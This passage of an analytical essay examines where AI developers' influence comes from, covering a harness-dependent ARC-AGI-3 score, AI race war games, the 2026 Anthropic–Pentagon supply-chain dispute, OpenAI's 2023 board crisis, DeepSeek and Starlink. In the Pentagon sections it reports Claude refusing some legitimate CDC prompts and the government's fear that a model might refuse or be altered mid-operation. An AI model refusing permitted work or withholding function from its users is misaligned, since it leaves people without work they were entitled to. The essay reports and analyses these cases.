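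Outside a study, reach multiplies the effect of persuasiveness. If an AI had conversations like these with 1% of a country's adults, the average shift across all adults would be about 0.13 points immediately and 0.02 points several months later. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the companies that control the strongest models could gain influence by deciding which positions those models will argue for. That would be true even if every campaign had equal access to the models.

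### The same model in different software

Even a measurement of capability alone can depend on more than the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Its organiser, ARC Prize, connects each AI model to the games through a *harness*, software that passes information between them and determines what the model can keep from earlier turns.

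In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the developer designed. For Astra, these preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

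Those two runs used different settings for how much reasoning Astra did. Comparing the harnesses at the same setting gives a clearer picture:

| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
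| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

Increasing the model's reasoning from none to the maximum adds 27.5 points with the Standard harness but only 1.9 with the Provider Adapter, because the model already scored close to 100% with that harness. The better harness makes the extra reasoning almost unnecessary, so adding up their separate effects would overstate their combined effect. Tarn's model and advisory seat, by contrast, each made the other more effective.

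Astra's capability score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the harness, the software used to run the model. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. OpenAI had already found that the harness made a large difference to its older models. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* described a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, while Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's own.

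The Standard harness is better for comparing developers' models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter is a better guide to what a developer can do with its own products. Neither measures what a customer will be able to do with a model. When Pentagon staff use a model through Ask Sage's workspace, for example, what they can do presumably depends partly on Ask Sage's software. Some of the capability that gives a developer influence over an army may therefore come from another supplier.

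### Role-play with governments and companies

Unlike the persuasion and ARC-AGI-3 tests, role-play exercises include governments that can regulate a developer, buy from it or take it over. But they make it much harder to tell what caused an outcome. In one of them, Intelligence Rising, teams play the US and Chinese governments and large technology companies as they try to develop AI that could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

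Each turn, every team chooses a few policy actions and decides how to use its research capacity without knowing what the others have chosen. A facilitator decides the results, often by rolling dice. The game keeps separate scores for soft power, hard power, cyber power and budget, so its designers evidently found it useful to separate them. Policy actions can change these scores, and the facilitator uses the scores to decide how the actions turn out.

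Several patterns recurred:

- Companies told governments that AI safety was important, but often neglected it themselves. No team delayed releasing the most advanced kind of AI because of immediate safety concerns, although facilitators offered this choice in almost every game.
- Companies usually sided with their own country's government. In quite a few games, US companies agreed to develop autonomous weapons in return for resources or favourable policies.
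- When the US government formed a partnership with a company late in the game, the company often kept the final decision about releasing the AI, while the government provided military protection.
- Teams with strong cyber power stole research from teams that were ahead in AI, sometimes wiping out a lead in the last turn.

The weapons deals and thefts are examples of conversion. In the deals, companies use technical capability to gain political favours, and in the thefts, a team uses its ability to break into computers to get better AI. But these games can't show how often either would happen in reality, or how much influence it would bring.

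Some of the patterns are partly built into the games' rules. The designers made companies advance faster than governments could respond unless the governments acted early, and in most games the companies did outpace them. Players also found it harder to nationalise companies in the United States than in China. But a US team that tried had to pass extra checks representing opposition from Congress or the courts, so this result partly reflects what the designers already believed.

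The evidence also comes from a small group of people. The three facilitators acknowledge that they helped design the game, ran it and then wrote about its lessons. They completed a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players worked in AI or were training to, and most of the in-person games took place in the United Kingdom. Their play as Chinese officials showed how they expected such officials to behave. Even Americans had trouble switching between playing a Democratic and a Republican president.

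These expectations are still worth knowing because some players may later have to make similar decisions. For example, players often objected to a scenario in which one company became rich enough to determine the future. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that the players may have been right about how markets work or found it hard to imagine something so unfamiliar. They mention the East India Company as a precedent.

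If facilitators gave one company a larger budget in a randomly chosen half of the games and changed nothing else, the difference between the two halves would provide causal evidence of how players respond to a richer company under those rules. The patterns from the 43 games are based on what facilitators remembered and recorded, not on comparisons of this kind.

### Testing two sources together

None of these studies varied two of the four sources together for a real developer. A researcher could try this by adapting the emails to Congress. Tarn might request meetings using four versions of the same message, mentioning its leading model, its advisory seat, both or neither. Comparing the four rates of access would show whether mentioning the seat changes the effect of mentioning the model.

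Tarn would have difficulty finding enough offices. Dividing 191 offices among four messages leaves about 48 for each. If around 10% of the offices in each group offered a senior official, the estimate of the interaction would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. That is more than the effect of mentioning donors in Kalla and Broockman's experiment, so Tarn would need thousands of offices to detect a modest interaction, and the House has only 435 members.

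The emails would also change only what officials had in mind when they replied. Tarn would have the same model and advisory seat throughout, and many officials would already know about both. An experiment on the sources themselves would have to take a model, a contract or an official role away from a developer at random, which no company would accept. Real developers usually lose one of these because somebody chose to remove it, often in response to how the developer was using its other sources of influence.

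## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026

In February 2026 the US government tried to end all of Anthropic's military business after the company refused to drop two limits on how the armed forces could use its models. The attempt was sudden, though not random, and court files and financial disclosures record what happened to the company's sales and official access afterwards. The dispute is therefore a useful test of whether a developer can lose one source of influence and keep the others.

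### From a contract clause to a ban

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists as undisputed that the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work. It also lists as undisputed that Anthropic's terms for military users always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare but permitted many other uses, including offensive cyber operations.

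In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's internal AI portal, and the Pentagon demanded a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

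Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", said the Pentagon had many other suppliers, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a *supply chain risk*, which would let the Pentagon exclude it, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

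At 3.47 p.m. the next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also told every contractor, supplier and partner of the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote the formal justification afterwards in a four-page memo. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They never reached a deal. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary purchasing procedures.

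### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. *Anthropic Challenges DoW's Supply Chain Risk Designation* (Reddy and Talati, 2026) explains that challenges under one of these laws go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The other lawsuit went to Judge Rita Lin in California.

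| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military purchasing | Section 4713, from a 2018 law on supply chain security |
| Other measures under challenge | Trump's order to agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors | None |
| Early decision | Lin blocked the measures on 26 March | The court left the designation in force on 8 April |
| Final decision | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September |
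| Did officials punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |

Both rulings can stand because the two laws define a supply chain risk differently. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and Lin found no good reason to think that Anthropic would. Section 4713 also covers a supplier that might "otherwise manipulate" a product. The D.C. Circuit's majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. A supplier with good intentions can do all of those things, so the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

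Together, the rulings allow the Pentagon to remove Claude from its own systems and to stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. Other agencies can still buy Claude, and contractors can still use it for other customers.

The rulings are harder to reconcile on why the government acted. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial motive, partly because Michael's memo gave the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason its risk level had risen. The appeals court found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term the department considered essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The courts ruled on different designations, but Hegseth made both in the same week over the same dispute, so his motives for them are unlikely to have been very different.

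Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the D.C. Circuit's decision to uphold the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, her dissent was about whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk. She presumably thought it did not.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full D.C. Circuit. It argued that the majority had stretched a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" to cover every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The administration replied on 18 November that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk (Freedom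 Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*).

### A slow break

The Pentagon kept using Claude after February. According to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*, it relied heavily on Claude to choose targets in the war with Iran, mainly through the Maven Smart System, a platform run by the software company Palantir. In June, Michael said that the move to other suppliers was about two-thirds complete, MeriTalk reports. By November, he was saying that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

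The military source of Anthropic's influence shrank over several months. This slow decline is evidence of how much the armed forces depended on the company. Because the break was still incomplete in March and April, Anthropic's sales and official access in those months do not show how the company would do after a complete one.

Trump's order spread the dispute to civilian agencies much faster. Within about a week, agencies including the Treasury, the State Department and the federal housing regulator had stopped using Claude or ordered staff to remove it, because the president told them to. Lin later ruled that eight agencies had unlawfully ended their use of Anthropic's products.

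### Revenue during the dispute

Anthropic reported annualised revenue, which scales recent sales up to a full year, of $14 billion in February 2026 and over $30 billion in April. *Anthropic Files Confidential S-1 for Potential 2026 IPO* reports that it exceeded $47 billion by May. Quarterly revenue followed a similar pattern. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reports the second-quarter figure from Anthropic's prospectus, and the first-quarter figure is the half-year total minus that amount. The third-quarter figure comes from Mowshowitz.

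| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Measures in force from the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $4.7 billion | Not available | All of them, from early March to 26 March |
| April–June | $11.6 billion | 145% | The Pentagon's exclusion |
| July–September | $16.8 billion | 45% | The Pentagon's exclusion |

Anthropic's revenue grew quickly in the second and third quarters, although the Pentagon's exclusion under Section 4713 was in force throughout. Over those six months, at least, the company could lose much of its military business without losing its economic source of influence. Its Pentagon contract had always been worth a small fraction of its sales.

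Lin blocked the wider ban 27 days after Trump and Hegseth announced it. In that time, more than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The company had a reason to give a high estimate, but an order forbidding every military supplier to do business with it could easily have cost that much.

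In March, Anthropic gave its customers a more reassuring account, saying that the designation restricted their use of Claude only as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. The two positions are compatible, because the statement described the formal designation and the estimate also covered the consequences of Hegseth's order to contractors. The cost of the dispute therefore depends on whether one counts those consequences.

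Rising revenue also doesn't show that the dispute cost nothing, because sales were already growing very fast. Amodei said that Anthropic had planned for tenfold annual growth but grew at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter, according to Analytics Drift, and almost two-thirds of that quarter came before the ban. Anthropic earned about $33.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If the dispute had cost it a hypothetical $3 billion, revenue would have been 8% lower than without the dispute. Nobody could detect a gap of that size in quarterly revenue that grew by 145% in one quarter and 45% in the next.

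The dispute may even have brought in customers. Lightsource reports that Claude's app passed ChatGPT in the app rankings around the time of the designation, and publicity could explain some of that. Publicity is less likely to explain why the number of customers spending over $1 million a year rose from about 500 to more than 1,000 between February and April. Businesses seldom commit so much money because of a news story, and demand for Anthropic's coding tool probably mattered more.

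No similar developer was unaffected by the dispute, so there is no good comparison for Anthropic. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the ban, so the dispute affected it in the opposite direction. OpenAI also reportedly missed some of its revenue and user targets, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*. This is only weak evidence against the idea that defence work quickly increases other sales, because the two companies differ in many other ways.

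The slower growth in the third quarter is also weak evidence of damage. Mowshowitz attributes it mainly to Anthropic's models becoming less competitive in practice. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic had already been in force for months, and the appeals court didn't uphold it until the last week of the quarter.

Investors were willing to fund Anthropic while the designation stood. The company joined the Nasdaq on 19 November after raising $81.3 billion, the most any company had raised in a share offering, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The shares were offered at $83, opened at $111.50 and closed their first day at $97.17. They were trading at about $88 the next morning, when Michael repeated the Pentagon's view on television. His remarks may have put off some buyers, but they can't explain the whole decline because the shares had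 already fallen the day before.

### Mythos and the White House accord

Anthropic also kept some of its access to officials. On 7 April it announced that it would provide Mythos, a model especially good at finding flaws in software, for defensive cybersecurity. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access to the model. On 17 April Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it.

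Lin cites news reports from around that time that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying Mythos. NASA had cut off at least some access to Anthropic's services only weeks earlier, and the National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department. Michael explained in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling.

Lin regarded these talks as evidence that officials didn't really fear sabotage. That inference is reasonable, but an official might distrust a supplier's model in a weapon and still want to use it to find flaws in government software, where people can check its findings before acting on them.

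The talks suggest that a technical source of influence can give a developer access to officials even without a good relationship with the armed forces. But Anthropic needed a court order as well as a good model. Lin had blocked Trump's order to all agencies about two weeks before Anthropic announced the project. If Trump's order had remained in force, NASA could not have adopted Mythos without an exception from the president.

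On 29 September, four days after it lost in the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic joined five other technology companies in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The voluntary accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The signature is evidence that Anthropic still had access to the White House, but not that it changed any decision there. According to MeriTalk, 29 September was also the deadline for the Pentagon and its contractors to remove all of Anthropic's software from their networks.

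### Restrictions built into Claude

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning is the strongest evidence that these sources of influence are hard to separate. The majority relied on the fact that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude to prevent it from doing certain tasks, and that these restrictions had more than once stopped government users from getting what they asked for. A technical fact about the model therefore helped decide whether the company could have a military relationship.

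The usage policy and the restrictions trained into Claude work differently. The policy is a set of promises by the customer. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those promises with the Pentagon, because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts or shut down a model once it was on military systems. A refusal that Claude learns in training takes effect even if no one at Anthropic knows about the request. In 2025, for example, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem.

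The government eventually abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the appeals court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Lin drew nearly the opposite conclusion from similar facts. She noted that a delivered model does not change, that Anthropic must train a new one to replace it, and that the Pentagon and outside companies test each new model before the military uses it. She wrote that, by the government's own concession, Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

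Control over training can't by itself explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic, because every developer trains its models and could change the next version. The Pentagon had also used Claude for about two years while Anthropic controlled its training. Then the department demanded unrestricted lawful use, and Anthropic publicly refused. Anthropic's control over the model's design interacted with this dispute over terms, and only the combination gave the Pentagon a legal reason to exclude the company.

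Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act is further evidence that the sources of influence are entangled. Lin saw a contradiction in proposing to treat Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before calling it a threat. The contradiction is smaller than it seems, because the more a military needs a product, the more dangerous it is if someone else can withhold it. Claude's quality made Anthropic valuable to the Pentagon, but also gave it a reason to consider taking away the company's right to set terms. A better model may therefore weaken a developer's institutional position as well as strengthen it.

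### The case against depending on Anthropic

The government's main argument was about what could happen in a crisis. Eric Hamilton, one of its lawyers, said the government worried that Anthropic would object to something the Pentagon was doing and manipulate the software so that it didn't work as expected. Government lawyers also argued that the Pentagon cannot evaluate AI models because they are "staggeringly enormous and opaque" (Fortune, 2026). If they are right, testing a model before use gives only limited reassurance, because the model might refuse in a situation that nobody had tested.

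The argument would apply even if Anthropic had good intentions, because a commander needs to know before an operation whether a tool will do its job. "Mass surveillance" and "autonomous" have unclear boundaries, so someone has to decide whether a borderline use is allowed. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of its technology in an operation. Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to that use, and there is no evidence in the record that the company tried to stop it.

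Even so, planners who expect a supplier to object may avoid an operation or choose a worse tool. Under Dahl's later definition, this is influence even if the supplier does nothing. Anthropic's executives are not elected and don't answer for the outcome of a war. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) made this objection to Lin's decision on behalf of a think tank close to Trump. He argued that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. The D.C. Circuit's majority likewise thought the president and the secretary should weigh these risks.

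I think this is a strong case for choosing another supplier, and a reasonable one for keeping Claude out of contractors' work on weapons. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose whichever supplier it wanted. But the argument doesn't support the wider measures of 27 February, since the possibility that Claude might refuse a task in a targeting system is no reason to stop an aircraft manufacturer from using it for payroll. According to Mondaq, the government conceded that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic.

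Replacing Anthropic also doesn't remove the problem, since OpenAI trains its own models too and says its Pentagon contracts have similar limits. Keeping several developers' models ready for the same job would reduce the Pentagon's dependence more than switching developers, but it would cost more.

### How the government could link the sources

Lin distinguished between the government's power as a customer and as a sovereign. As a customer, the Pentagon can stop buying Claude, which ends Anthropic's military relationship and removes a little of its revenue. As a sovereign, the government can order others to stop dealing with Anthropic. Hegseth's order to contractors used a military dispute to attack Anthropic's economic source of influence directly. The earlier model of Tarn's finances gave the link between two sources a fixed strength, but here an official tried to strengthen the link by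 order.

That attempt failed because Anthropic could go to court. Its ordinary legal rights, an institutional source of influence, kept its economic source largely separate from its military one. A developer in a country where courts do not overrule the defence ministry might have lost both. Anthropic's experience is therefore evidence that the sources were separable under American law in 2026, but weaker evidence that they are separable for developers elsewhere.

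The government can also affect a developer's sales through means other than defence contracts. In June the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both models for all customers to comply. The department later lifted the restrictions. Anthropic's prospectus lists this episode and the Pentagon dispute among the government actions that could hurt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

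Military and commercial losses can also spread without such an order. A contractor that works for both the Pentagon and private customers may find it easier to drop Claude entirely than to maintain two sets of software and prove that it never mixes them. Neither court ruling prevents this, and nobody appears to have published a count of contractors that have done it.

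## Three events in which one source changed: OpenAI, DeepSeek and Starlink

The Pentagon dispute involved one company under one country's courts. In each of three other events, a different source of influence changed suddenly or was used for the first time. OpenAI's board used its legal authority in November 2023 to dismiss the company's chief executive. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with little revenue or official standing, released a model in January 2025 that alarmed investors in American technology companies. From 2022, Ukraine's army came to depend on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Starlink isn't an AI system, but SpaceX now owns xAI, the developer of Grok.

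For each event, I ask which source changed, what followed, what else changed at the same time, and what the order of events can show.

### OpenAI's board against its staff

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and in 2019 set up a for-profit subsidiary, which the nonprofit's board controlled. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in the subsidiary, but neither Microsoft nor the other investors had a vote on the board. On Friday 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications". According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, the board told Microsoft soon after it told Altman but did not notify other investors, and OpenAI's managers learned of the decision from the public announcement.

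The dismissal took effect at once, and the board appointed two interim chief executives in three days. But the board couldn't make the staff accept the decision. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, resigned that Friday, along with three senior researchers and dozens of others. On Monday about 500 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. By the afternoon more than 700 of about 770 had signed, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). The Decoder (2023) gives a later count of 730, or 95%. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

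Microsoft made the employees' threat to leave much more credible. It announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023), and the employees claimed in their letter that Microsoft had assured them of jobs. They could have left without this offer, but they would have had to find another employer with enough computing power. If Microsoft had hired only the two executives, it would have had to rebuild the rest of the team. The staff's know-how and Microsoft's money therefore strengthened each other as sources of pressure on the board.

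The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reports that, over the same weekend, OpenAI's customers were approaching Anthropic and Cohere, another developer, in case the trouble continued, and rivals were trying to recruit its researchers. Several investors wanted Altman back. Employees also had a financial reason to want the crisis to end, since they had been about to sell some of their shares at a price valuing the company at about $86 billion. Nobody can tell from the signatures how many people signed out of loyalty to Altman, to protect their shares, or because their colleagues had signed.

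The board's legal authority was real. It could remove Altman, and it did. But it wanted OpenAI to carry on without him, which depended on staff who could choose to leave. Ilya Sutskever's 2026 testimony in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI supports this reading. Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the directors behind the dismissal, said that he later signed the letter supporting Altman to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). By his account, the staff's threat to leave outweighed the board's authority but did not change his view of Altman's conduct.

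The board also used its authority badly. RTÉ reports that Sutskever testified he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying", yet the staff complained that the board hadn't explained its decision. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an account by the journalist Keach Hagey, gives an example of what the directors knew. Altman told them that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, but one director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one. Mira Murati, who was interim chief executive for part of that weekend and signed the staff's letter, testified that Altman told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that there had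 been misunderstandings and that he "was not trying to deceive the board".

If the directors had presented this evidence to the staff on the first day, fewer people might have signed. The board lost after it surprised the staff and gave them almost no reasons, while a rich partner was offering them jobs, so its defeat doesn't show that a board must lose to a developer's staff.

### Who controls OpenAI now

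OpenAI completed a restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit became a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. According to The Decoder, this plan replaced an earlier one to separate the two completely.

| Holder | Share of the for-profit | Other means of control |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | About 26% | Appoints all the directors and can replace them at any time |
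| Microsoft | About 27% | Access to OpenAI's technology through 2032 |
| Staff and other investors | About 47% | Staff can threaten to leave |

Neowin reports the appointment rights and the shares of the last two holders, and the Foundation holds the remaining shares. Fortune (2025) reports Microsoft's technology rights and says the deal ended Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing.

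Legal control and ownership are clearly separate at OpenAI on paper, but less so in practice. The Foundation holds about a quarter of the shares and chooses every director of the company, while Microsoft holds slightly more shares but has no such right. When the restructuring took effect, however, every Foundation director, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, so the Foundation could have overruled the company only through people who were already running it.

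The Foundation also has more to lose than the 2023 board did. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor (2025), valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion. If another staff revolt halved the company's value, the Foundation would lose about $65 billion that it could otherwise spend on its mission. The stake makes the Foundation richer but may make its directors less willing to use their legal authority.

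Money also influenced the timing of the restructuring. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) reports that $22.5 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the restructuring. This condition gave OpenAI a strong reason to change its legal structure, but the nonprofit kept control, which it would have lost in a full split.

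### DeepSeek and the fall in Nvidia's shares

DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step, on 20 January 2025, along with a free app. A week later Nvidia, the main supplier of chips for training AI, lost more market value in one day than any company had before. StratNews Global's *Nvidia Sees Historic $593 Billion Drop Amid DeepSeek Disruption* puts the loss at $593 billion, while Baystreet's *Nvidia’s Market Cap Drops By A Record $589 Billion* puts it at $589 billion, about 17% of the company's value. The previous record, $279 billion, was also Nvidia's. Arm, Broadcom and Oracle each fell by more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*.

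Here the technical source changed first, but it's less clear why investors reacted as they did. Many apparently feared that developers could now build advanced models with fewer or cheaper chips, which would hurt Nvidia directly. Others may have feared that a cheap rival would take customers from American AI companies, leaving them less to spend on chips. The falls in the share prices of Oracle, which rents out computing power, and Broadcom, which designs chips, fit both explanations. Both fears could prove wrong in the long run, since cheaper AI may increase use so much that total demand for chips rises.

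The timing suggests that attention mattered as well. In December 2024, DeepSeek had published V3, the model that R1 builds on, and estimated that its final training run cost under $6 million. Investors who followed the research therefore had a month to react to the low cost, and a week to react to R1, before the sell-off. The app became extremely popular during that week, so some of the selling was probably a response to the publicity or to other people's selling.

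The app was also free, and DeepSeek let anyone download and run the model. A model of the same quality sold at an American developer's prices would also have been a technical advance, but it might have worried investors much less. Capability, price and openness all changed together, so the fall in Nvidia's shares can't be attributed to capability alone.

The $589 billion is also a poor measure of DeepSeek's influence. Nvidia's shareholders lost that value, and DeepSeek gained nothing from it. DeepSeek influenced the investors under Dahl's 1957 definition but probably not under his later one, since there's no evidence that it wanted Nvidia's shares to fall.

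Within ten days of the fall, Italy's data protection authority had ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and Australia had banned its products from government devices. In China, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was among the business leaders who met President Xi Jinping in February, and many government services adopted the company's models. An index with a single institutional score for each developer would not show that the same technical advance gained DeepSeek official standing in China but led to restrictions in Italy and Australia.

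Liang attended a meeting with China's premier, Li Qiang, on the day DeepSeek released R1, a week before the market reacted. The market's reaction therefore can't have led to his access to senior officials, though the earlier release of V3 may have.

DeepSeek's technical advance brought in money much more slowly. In March 2025 the company estimated that it would earn about $562,000 a day if it charged the full R1 price for every request. Even that would be only about $205 million a year, and DeepSeek said its actual revenue was much lower because most people used its models free or at a discount. Its technical capability and revenue were therefore separable for at least a few weeks, partly because the company chose to give its work away.

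DeepSeek also could not easily turn money into better technology. Liang had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the American ban on exporting advanced chips to China, not a lack of money. Tarn, the invented developer, can buy chips whenever it has the cash, but a developer under export controls may have the cash and still be unable to buy them. How much its economic strength can add to its technical strength therefore depends on another country's law.

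### Disputed decisions over Kherson and Crimea

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Two days later Mykhailo Fedorov, a deputy prime minister, asked Musk on Twitter for Starlink, and Musk replied within ten hours that the service was active. By September Ukrainian soldiers were using it to talk to their commanders, watch video from drones and aim artillery, according to a Reuters investigation in Insurance Journal (2025). SpaceX had acquired a military source of influence in about seven months, but it had earned very little money from it, since it had supplied the first terminals itself. Musk said in October that the company was on track to spend $100 million on Ukraine by the end of the year.

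There are two disputes about what Musk did with this influence that September, and people often confuse them.

| | Kherson | Crimea |
|---|---|---|
| What Musk allegedly did | Ordered staff to cut coverage during a Ukrainian counteroffensive | Refused to provide coverage for an attack on Russian ships |
| Who says so | Three people familiar with the order, who spoke to Reuters | Musk, after his biographer published a different account |
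| The reply | SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" but did not say what was wrong | Musk denied that he had switched anything off |

Reuters' three sources said that an engineer passed on the Kherson order and that staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. They believed that Musk feared a Russian nuclear response, but Reuters could not establish his reason. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces blamed the outage for the failure to surround Russian troops in the town of Beryslav. Reuters could not establish the exact date or how long the outage lasted. One witness near the front said it lasted several hours, and another said several days.

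Musk's public statements contradict the report. In March 2025 he wrote that "Starlink will never turn off its terminals" (quoted in Zadorozhnyy, *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*). Some of the soldiers' evidence fits either account. A drone specialist told Reuters that the connection failed as troops began to advance, which could also have happened if SpaceX had never extended coverage that far. But the three people said that coverage had previously reached Ukraine's border with Russia, and if they are right, somebody must have reduced it.

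The Crimea story has changed more than once. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography that Musk had told engineers to switch off coverage near the Crimean coast. Musk replied that there had been no coverage there and that he had turned down an emergency request to provide it. Snopes (2023) points out that Musk was in effect admitting he had decided to prevent the attack. Isaacson accepted the correction and then added that he had mistakenly thought Musk made this policy on the night of the attack, because Musk now said it was already in place (Fortune, 2023).

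Whether Musk switched off a service or declined to switch it on matters a great deal for judging whether he broke a promise, but less for measuring his influence. We measure his influence by comparing what happened with what would have happened if he had decided the other way. If the reports are accurate, his decision made a difference in both cases.

The size of that difference depends on which outcome an analyst chooses. The outage may have been decisive for the encirclement at Beryslav, but Ukraine later recaptured both that town and the city of Kherson, so the outage's effect on who controlled the territory at the end of the year may have been close to zero.

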